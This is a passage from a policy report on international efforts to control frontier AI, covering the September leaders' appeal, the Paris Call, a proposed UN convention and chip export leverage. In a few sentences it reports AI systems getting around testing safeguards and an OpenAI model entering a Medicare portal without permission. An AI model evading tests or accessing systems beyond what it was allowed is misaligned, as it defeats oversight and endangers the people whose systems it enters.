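Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was reacting to warnings from AI companies. He told the news agency NTB that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). The week before, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had warned publicly about the speed of AI development.

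Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that states can compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that they should cooperate, according to the Finnish presidency's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, added that the most advanced models should develop only as fast as people can keep control of them. The appeal contains no pause or speed limit. It mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, which is consistent with the breaches of the summer.

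### The three requests

The leaders ask something different of companies, governments and the UN:

1. Companies should have transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people who get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
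3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

How much an evaluator can find depends on access. Someone who can only chat with the released version of a closed model may see it refuse to help with a biological weapon, but won't learn what it could do without its safeguards. Testing that requires a version without them, which the developer has to supply. The leaders want "sufficient access" but don't say who decides what is sufficient. They also ask companies for "mandatory" testing, though only a legislature or a regulator can make a test compulsory.

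Testing before release would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI never meant to release that model. The leaders ask governments to share incident reports but do not ask companies to report incidents, so sharing helps only if a company has already told a government.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as finding unknown software flaws without human help. It could cover the efficient models that South Korea's compute threshold misses. But someone has to measure the ability, and when Singapore and South Korea tested the same agents, the two countries' scores differed widely. Without outside evaluators, the new institution would learn that a model had crossed the threshold only if the developer chose to report it.

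Convening states is a modest power, since existing institutions can already do it. The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September.

### Who signed

Reports of the number of signatories differ because they count different things. The list on the Finnish presidency's site has 22 names, including Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and two Finns, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo. That leaves 20 countries at launch: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

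The Dutch government published the text the next day, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission that day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Finnish list has 21 national leaders, so she may have counted people, or another country may have joined overnight. The appeal stayed open for signature. By 2 November about 30 countries had signed an AI safety appeal that is almost certainly this one, according to a Slovak news agency report, Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

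Stanciuc names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important absentees. South Korea, Brazil and Vietnam, which have AI laws or bills, were also missing from the first list. None of the 20 signatories has a frontier developer, so they were asking for controls on companies that other governments would have to supervise.

Some signatories can act on part of the appeal at home. Eight of the 20 are EU members, and the EU's AI Act already requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate those models. Albanese signed about two days after his office learned of the Medicare breach. His November plan would turn the appeal's requests on evaluation and incident reports into Australian law.

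### Singapore's proposal for a treaty

Singapore's prime minister had signed the appeal, but his government wanted a more formal agreement. On 26 September the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, used Singapore's speech to the General Assembly to call for talks on a UN convention, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution.

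A framework convention is a treaty that sets general commitments and leaves detailed limits to later agreements. Governments used this approach to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained few firm obligations, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on specific chemicals two years later. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention has the same form.

According to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026), Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a safety pause while the United States and China were speeding up, and saw more use in institutions that can set safeguards and standards. He also argued that states of any size are better off under rules than under "hard, crude power", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026).

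Singapore has a reason to want a treaty even though it has no binding AI law of its own. A small state that legislates alone risks losing companies to its neighbours, and a treaty would remove that risk by applying the same rules everywhere. But a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so this works only if the United States and China join.

### Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China signed the September appeal. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, and the Brazilian Senate's news service reported in early October that they had ruled out AI regulation at the meeting. A deal between the two countries would have been the fastest route to international control.

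The American refusal was predictable, because in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to centralize control over AI. China does not object to a new institution as such, since Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but it has an obvious interest in shaping one.

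### The Paris Call

France brought some of the absentees and the companies into a second declaration. President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November with about 50 participants, many of them by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The resulting Paris Call cites the September appeal as groundwork.

The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and also adds "verification" to the subjects on which the participants want quick results. Three of the six large countries absent in September had therefore signed a joint text within seven weeks, but its demands are more limited on most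 points.

| Subject | September appeal | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Independent, with sufficient access | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Signatories recognise the value of stronger reporting |
| International institution | UN members explore one that can set standards and enable verification | Signatories explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
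| Capability thresholds | States meet when a model crosses one | Not mentioned |
| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers can stop models they control, including in training and internal use |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments offer confidential channels |

The shutdown commitment is stronger than anything in the September appeal, and it covers the situation in which OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal. But the commitment alone would not have helped, because OpenAI took weeks to notice the intrusion.

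OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the declaration, along with smaller firms such as Mistral AI and Cohere. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta did not, and that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part without the United States signing. xAI did not sign either, so two of the five best-resourced American developers have made these promises. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. It contains no shared risk limits, meaning agreed levels of danger at which a developer has to stop.

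After Paris, Norway's digital minister and Britain's AI minister agreed on 12 November to explore closer cooperation between their governments on international AI governance, and between Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, on testing and evaluation. Their agreement, set out in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations. Britain may matter more as host of the G20, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global AI agreement during its coming presidency. The Norwegian government is also writing an AI safety strategy, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026).

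Neither of the November documents announces negotiations on a treaty or an institution.

### A precedent: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also grew out of a proposal by a small state that could not compel others to accept it. In October 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, submitted a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly against the further spread of nuclear weapons. He withdrew it for lack of support and submitted a new version each year. The United States abstained in 1960, partly because it wanted to remain free to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. In December 1961 the Assembly adopted Aiken's resolution unanimously.

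Turning the resolution into a treaty took several more years. China's first nuclear test in October 1964 made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons look more urgent, and the United States later gave up its plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical draft treaties in August 1967. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, when Ireland and Finland signed it, and took effect in March 1970.

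Aiken got the principle accepted before the superpowers' interests changed. Singapore's proposal is better suited to doing the same than the September appeal, because a government can bring a draft resolution back to the Assembly every year, while a list of leaders' names goes out of date with each election. The Chatham House researchers who expect real coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis are in effect expecting an equivalent of the Chinese nuclear test. If they are right, it would help to have a text ready when that crisis happens.

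The nuclear bargain was much easier for the large powers to accept, however. The treaty let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and barred its other members from getting them. The five promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The September appeal would put its main restrictions on companies in the United States and China. Its signatories also have little to trade. Ireland and other states without the bomb could promise never to build one, but a promise from Finland not to build a frontier model would mean little because it isn't building one.

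A closer AI equivalent would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous capabilities away from everyone else, for example by restricting which models developers release with open weights. Both governments might see an advantage in that. Such an agreement would not address the breaches of 2026, which began inside the leading companies.

Nuclear material was also easier to inspect than AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957, and its inspectors could count and weigh uranium and plutonium. A trained model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, and inspectors would have to test it to learn what it can do. They could count chips and data centres, but computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

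The treaty opened for signature almost ten years after Aiken's first draft and took effect more than eleven years after it. At that pace, a treaty that grew out of the September appeal would open for signature in mid-2036 and take effect in early 2038. States moved faster on the ozone treaties, but those treaties regulated a few chemicals for which industry was finding substitutes.

An AI treaty could start without every large power. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect once Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it, and France and China joined only in 1992. But an AI treaty that included neither the United States nor China would cover hardly any frontier models. Large powers can also leave treaties. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs,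 cites the American withdrawal from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and Russia's suspension of New START in 2023. It describes global arms control as at a low ebb.

### The four questions

Neither the September appeal nor the Paris Call is in force as law, and Singapore's convention is only a proposal.

The appeal imposes no duties on frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted commitments in Paris, but these are voluntary, and the commitment on outside evaluation covers only what is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that gives access to the same evaluators as before can claim to have kept that promise.

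Neither text is enforceable. The Paris signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format, so outsiders could at least check whether they keep that promise.

No developer has publicly attributed a change in its safety practice to the September appeal. The shutdown commitment could lead to such a change because it also covers models that a company uses only internally. If OpenAI or Anthropic builds shutdown controls because of the Paris commitment, the controls will probably apply worldwide, since a company trains its models for all markets at once.

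## Chips, lithography machines and data centres as leverage

Frontier developers train their models on specialised chips, and companies in a few states without a frontier lab control several stages of making those chips. A developer that cannot buy chips has to stop expanding, which is a far heavier penalty than a Korean fine worth seconds of its revenue. The Netherlands and Taiwan already refuse some exports on national security grounds. As far as the public record shows, no state has tied a sale to how an AI developer tests or secures its models.

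### How companies make an AI chip

An AI chip passes through five stages:

1. **Design.** Nvidia, or a cloud company such as Google, designs the chip in the United States, mostly with American software.
2. **Fabrication.** TSMC builds the circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. A lithography machine projects each layer's pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch the pattern and add material. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A wafer spends about three months in the plant.
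3. **Memory.** The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.
4. **Packaging.** TSMC or a specialist firm mounts the processor and the memory on a common base.
5. **Installation.** Manufacturers assemble the chips into servers, and cloud companies put the servers into data centres. Many developers rent the chips there and never own them.

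| Stage | Leading suppliers | Share | Next rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% | Samsung 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 50% and 33% | Micron (United States) 18% |

The claim that ASML has a monopoly is from Gore-Langton (2026), *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. The other market shares are for the second quarter of 2026. TSMC's share is from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and its rivals' shares are from Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The memory shares are from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) and add up to 101 percent, presumably because of rounding.

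TSMC's 72.5 percent covers contract chips of every kind, including cheap ones for cars, so it understates the company's hold on AI chips. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM sales. The investment bank Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung sold 8.7 billion dollars of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix 7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. This would matter little for South Korea's leverage, because both firms are Korean.

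Singapore does not dominate any stage of the supply chain, but it has more than 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity and is a centre for billing in the chip trade. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18 percent of its revenue to customers in Singapore, while shipments there accounted for less than 2 percent.

### The Netherlands and ASML

EU law lists dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, and national governments decide on export licences for them. A member state can also control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The EU waives individual licences for exports to a group of close partners that does not include Taiwan or South Korea, so ASML already needs a licence from the Dutch government to ship an EUV machine to TSMC or SK Hynix.

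The Netherlands has refused extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines only to China. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale there at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and bought more than 13 billion dollars' worth between 2024 and early 2026. They can make advanced chips on these machines, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, by exposing each wafer several times, but this costs more and produces more waste.

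In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require export licences for the more advanced DUV lithography machines. A year later it added two older models whose export the United States had been controlling itself, which returned the licensing decisions for those models to the Dutch government.

ASML can afford to lose some Chinese business while AI demand is this strong. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the company expects about 20 percent of its sales this year to come from China. ASML still had record sales of 11.7 billion euros in the third quarter.

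### The Nexperia dispute

The Netherlands faced retaliation over Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes no AI chips. Nexperia, which the Chinese firm Wingtech owns, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time. For a year, his order barred Nexperia from moving assets or changing its business or management without his approval. He was worried that its European know-how and production would move to China. A court in Amsterdam separately suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng.

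The United States had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist, and court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to avoid the same restrictions.

China's commerce ministry responded within four days by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in China, which packaged about 70 percent of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. China started granting exemptions in November, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The dispute between the company's European and Chinese halves continued.

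The Dutch government had legal power over the company but had not secured the later stages of its production, and it came under pressure through German and Japanese carmakers that were not involved in the dispute. The chips cost only a few cents each, but the government gave way after seven weeks.

### Taiwan's licences and its limits on moving production

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act lets the government require a permit for exports of strategic high-tech goods. In June 2025 the government added Huawei and SMIC to the list of buyers that need one. In September 2025 it announced a permit requirement for 47 kinds of chip product going to South Africa, which had demanded that Taiwan move its representative office out of Pretoria. It suspended the measure two days later, after South Africa asked for talks. The South African case comes closest to the leverage this section discusses, because Taiwan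 used chips to influence a policy unrelated to chips.

Other laws keep TSMC's newest technology in Taiwan. The National Security Act lists core technologies, including the processes for making the most advanced chips, and punishes taking them abroad with up to twelve years in prison. In August 2025 prosecutors used it against people accused of stealing secrets of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. An amendment passed in April 2025 also lets the government refuse a large investment abroad on national security grounds. Officials first described the resulting limit on technology used abroad as one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan, and by late 2025 as two generations.

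In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 8 percent of its wafer revenue from the 2-nanometre process, 33 percent from the 3-nanometre process and 28 percent from the 5-nanometre generation (박 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Its Arizona plant started with 4-nanometre chips, which belong to the 5-nanometre generation and are therefore two generations behind the 2-nanometre process.

The limit preserves Taiwan's leverage by keeping customers dependent on the island.

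### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires permits to export strategic goods, and a separate law requires government approval to export "national core technologies", which include advanced memory. The government has used these powers mainly to stop know-how from leaking. There is no known case of it withholding memory chips to change another government's policy.

A South Korean threat to withhold HBM would be strong because, without the two Korean firms, buyers would be left with Micron, which has less than a fifth of the market and not much spare capacity. But the Korean firms have also promised much of their output in advance. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, according to Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, and if the government blocked those deliveries, it would put its own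 company in breach of contract.

Singapore controls strategic goods under a 2002 law, but its government has said it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export rules. It does prosecute fraud, and in February 2025 it charged three men with lying about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. American lawmakers are now asking whether US officials mishandled another diversion case, involving the Singaporean firm Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

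Singapore has stronger power over land and electricity. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and when it resumed in 2022 it made operators compete for a small amount of capacity and meet strict energy-efficiency standards. It could add a safety condition to that competition, much as Australia could tie approval of large sites to a developer's record. A developer that disliked the condition could build across the Malaysian border in Johor, where many operators have already gone.

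### Conditions that governments have attached to chips

The nearest precedents for conditional supply are American. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It divided the world into tiers for chip exports and put controls on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. According to *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a trade-law note, buyers that accepted certain safety and security measures would have received large clusters of chips. The measures were mainly meant to prevent theft and resale. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

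In January 2026 the United States set conditions for selling certain AI chips to China, which the Federal Register (2026) lists:

- shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States
- the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use
- an outside laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States

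That laboratory examines the chips, not the models later trained on them. According to IO+, Nvidia also pays the US government a quarter of the proceeds from its advanced chip sales to China.

Governments have therefore set conditions on quantity, customers, security and money, but none has required a buyer, or the developer behind the buyer, to let anyone evaluate a model.

### The American hold over the same chokepoints

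The United States could make it very hard for any of these states to act alone, because their leading companies depend on American parts and tools. ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its EUV machines. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all based in California.

Washington extends this hold through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose main equipment is. In 2020 it applied the rule to Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying one of its largest customers within months, although neither company is American. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach to chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth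 memory in December 2024. Dutch and Japanese machines were exempted because the two countries had controls of their own.

Congress may now take that exemption away. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would give allies that make such machines 150 days to match American controls on China, with one possible 90-day extension. If a country did not, the Commerce Department would have to claim jurisdiction over its machines and refuse licences to service those already in listed Chinese plants. The bill covers foreign items with any American content. Washington could lift its controls once the ally had adopted its own, but would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened its rules.

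The bill isn't law, but its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill this month. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Dutch foreign ministry considers such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to". In June, however, he joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, on the same trip on which he lobbied against the bill (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026).

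Defence ties strengthen the American position. Taiwan relies on American weapons and on the possibility of American help against a Chinese attack. South Korea hosts about 28,500 US troops, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO and flies American fighter jets. The defence bill that may carry the MATCH Act also contains the year's Indo-Pacific provisions, which Cooper and Burke (2026) list in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

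Export controls let the United States forbid a sale but not force one. They worked against Huawei because Washington wanted TSMC to stop supplying it. If Taiwan stopped supplying American companies, the foreign direct product rule would not help, and Washington would have to threaten Taiwan with something else.

### The November 2026 rule for Singapore and remote use

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 concerns data centres more than chipmakers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its two main parts.

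Exporting advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now requires an American licence, because BIS sees a risk that the chips will end up in China. Buyers with American headquarters are excluded from this requirement, so a Singaporean cloud company needs a licence for chips that Microsoft could send to its own data centre in Singapore without one, subject to reporting. That makes Singapore more dependent on the American companies whose models it might want to regulate.

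The other part covers remote use. Chinese companies could previously use chips they were not allowed to import by renting them in foreign data centres. Now anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In theory, that many chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about five months. The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

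BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that before. Singapore had little room to object. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, promised that legitimate businesses would keep trusted access to AI infrastructure (CNA, *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure*, 2026). She cannot guarantee this alone, since Washington issues the licences.

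### If Taiwan made supply conditional

Suppose Taiwan's government let TSMC export advanced AI chips only for use by developers that allow an independent body to evaluate their models. No Taiwanese government has proposed this, but working through the example shows how strong its leverage is.

The rule would be hard to write because TSMC sells to Nvidia and other designers, not to OpenAI or Anthropic. The condition would have to pass from the designer to the cloud company and then to the developer. The new American rule on remote use shows how a government can do this. Taiwan could require a licence whenever an exporter knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a developer without a valid evaluation. Nvidia would then demand written assurances from cloud companies, which would demand them from developers. The licence should depend on whether the evaluation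 took place with adequate access, not on a score, because tests of agents are not yet reliable enough.

A safety rule of this kind would affect all the main American developers. Most of them train on Nvidia's chips, Google also uses its own, and TSMC makes both. The rule would affect Chinese developers less, because SMIC makes Huawei's chips in China. Officials in Washington would certainly point out, correctly, that it favours China in the short run.

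The effect would arrive gradually:

| Time after the rule starts | Effect on a developer without an evaluation |
|---|---|
| First days | Finished chips wait in Taiwan; chips already in data centres run as before |
| First weeks | Server makers use up the chips they hold, and new data centres open partly empty |
| Six months | A developer that planned to double its capacity in a year has about 70 percent of what it planned to have by then |
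| A year or more | The first chips redesigned for another manufacturer might arrive |

Stockpiled chips would reduce the impact, but probably not for long, because demand exceeds supply and cloud companies install chips as soon as they get them. If Taiwan gave several months' notice, as a fair regulator would, the companies would order chips early.

Other plants would help a little. TSMC's Arizona plant lies outside Taiwan's export controls, although some of its chips have had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Samsung's contract chipmaking business would have to grow about twelvefold to replace TSMC's, and moving a chip design to another manufacturer means redoing much of the work. The chips already installed would do the most to soften an embargo. A hundred thousand of them, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would pass South Korea's threshold in under twelve days, and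 most of this year's Claude models stayed below it. An embargo would therefore limit how fast a developer could grow and how many customers it could serve, but it would not stop the developer from training another dangerous model.

Taiwan would pay heavily too. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter was 46.7 billion dollars, about half a billion a day. Chips at 7 nanometres and below made up 79 percent of wafer revenue, so halting all exports of them would cost up to 400 million dollars a day. A rule covering only AI chips would cost less, since phone chips are made with the same processes.

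The United States would probably begin its retaliation with threats within days. It could put tariffs on Taiwanese goods, delay arms deliveries or stop American firms from servicing the machines in TSMC's plants. Ending that servicing would hurt American customers almost as much as Taiwan, so threats over tariffs and arms are more believable. Washington could also withhold American models from Taiwan, as it did with Anthropic's in June. China, which claims Taiwan, would welcome the dispute.

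A settlement might come quickly, however, because an outside evaluation costs very little compared with a delayed data centre, and OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a weak version of this condition in Paris. If the choice were theirs alone, both would probably sign within weeks. The obstacle would be the US government, which would not want Taiwan to set the terms on which American companies develop AI. My guess is that Taiwan would exempt the United States or suspend the rule before chips ran short, much as the Netherlands backed down over Nexperia.

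### If the Netherlands did the same with ASML

A Dutch condition would be slower and less direct. ASML's customers are chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron, so the condition would have to reach developers through one more layer of companies. Refusing to export new EUV machines would not affect chip supply for a year or more, because a machine takes months to install and existing ones would keep running.

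Servicing would be a faster lever. EUV machines need constant maintenance, spare parts and software updates from ASML, and without them production would start to fall within weeks or months. The MATCH Act applies the same idea to China with a servicing ban.

The Dutch government would have to argue that an unevaluated model threatens public security, one of the two grounds on which EU law allows national export controls. After the Medicare breach this argument is not absurd, but the link between a lithography machine in Taiwan and a model in California is indirect. The United States could easily retaliate by stopping shipments of light sources from San Diego. ASML could not build new EUV machines without them, and no other company could replace ASML, so both sides would lose the next generation of chips. ASML might also respond by expanding abroad. In 2024 the Dutch government promised 2.5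 billion euros for the region around ASML after the company had hinted at doing so.

### Proposals for using chokepoints together

Several researchers want states without frontier labs to combine their leverage, though mostly to secure access to AI rather than to make it safer. Chatham House suggests that a middle power (a state with influence but without the weight of the United States or China) should become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, citing ASML and TSMC as examples. The state could then offer its speciality in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. Chatham House also suggests that middle powers pool their bargaining power so that none of them can be isolated. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues for small groups of states whose firms make complementary parts, which would spread leverage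 evenly enough to deter pressure from the superpowers.

A coalition for safety would need at least the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and preferably Japan, which makes many of the chipmaking chemicals and machines. Together they could stop a developer from playing one supplier off against another. They would also share the retaliation, and Washington would find it harder to punish four allies than one.

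There are serious objections to using this leverage. Liu herself warns that countries lose leverage by using it. After Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, likewise thinks export limits on China only encourage rivals to develop their own machines. He has an interest in protecting sales, but the Korean case supports him. The United States is already paying to bring chip production home, and a safety embargo would give it a reason to pay more.

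Members would also be tempted to leave, because Samsung would gain if TSMC withheld chips, and Washington could offer an exemption to the first state that gave in. Chatham House thinks pooling works best when states face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce discipline. South Korea and Taiwan compete in chips, and Japan and South Korea have already used trade against each other. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, which makes a formal treaty with it difficult.

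A more modest plan would be for governments to ask the suppliers for information. TSMC knows how many AI chips it makes and for which designers, the memory makers know how much HBM goes with them, and ASML knows where its machines are. If the governments concerned collected these figures, they could estimate how much computing power each large buyer was adding, which would give the inspectors of any future AI treaty something to count. The condition would then place no burden on developers, and the US government would find it harder to object to reporting than to an embargo. The information would help to show where the next model is likely to appear, though not what it can do.

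## Whether foreign rules change what frontier developers do

Laws outside the United States and China have changed where frontier developers launch products, how they handle personal data and what they file with regulators. Most of the documented cases come from the EU or its member states. In one, Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text for users everywhere to comply with the EU's AI Act. There is no public record of a foreign law leading a developer to hold back a model worldwide, or of a foreign law from outside the EU changing how a developer tests its models.

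### How a rule could spread

EU rules can spread because other legislatures copy them, or because a company applies them to its product everywhere when one version costs less than several. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that large American technology companies would be particularly likely to apply the rules everywhere for systems the EU AI Act calls high-risk. This forecast is untested because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

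Legislatures have copied the EU AI Act unevenly. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, names Peru, which has two AI laws, as a country that followed the Act, and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan also followed it, but none of the three copied its chapter on general-purpose models, which matters most to frontier developers. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) thinks the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions pursue similar goals in their own ways and learn from the results.

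Whether companies extend EU rules to other markets depends on what a rule makes them change. Schwab and colleagues describe researcher Joel Christoph's argument that AI differs from data protection. To comply with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, firms rebuilt their data systems and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documents for Europe. Schwab and colleagues also cite a reply by Iradukunda (2025), who points out that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so a company that signs the Code will tend to follow it worldwide. Both arguments can be right if companies limit the extra paperwork to Europe but use the changed model everywhere.

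In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) also proposes that the EU create a standard summary of every evaluation, covering the model version, the evaluators' access, their methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards they examined. A regulator in Japan or Australia could then read the report that a developer wrote for the EU and decide whether it was good enough. Small states would gain most, because a developer has little reason to write a separate report for each of them.

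Smaller states can also set a precedent that larger ones turn into law. In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. In February 2025, around the time of the next summit, in Paris, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs and xAI published a draft. The EU's Code then asked its signatories for such frameworks, and California's SB 53 required large developers to publish them. The summit was only part of the cause, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, and Californian senators were already debating SB 1047 when the companies met in Seoul.

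### States as go-betweens

A state might also gain influence by checking and translating between the large powers. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", states that have technical capacity and ties to several powers but cannot force rules on anyone.

Even someone with full access to a modern AI model's parameters may be unable to trace why it gave a particular answer, and companies and governments have commercial and security reasons to keep details secret. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as certification, audits and disclosure. The argument is that, because the United States and China cannot reliably verify each other's claims about AI, a country both trust to run these procedures could gain influence over the rules.

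| Strategy | Country | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay and hedging | South Korea | It avoids committing to either power, so both have a reason to accommodate it | American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their Chinese chip plants |
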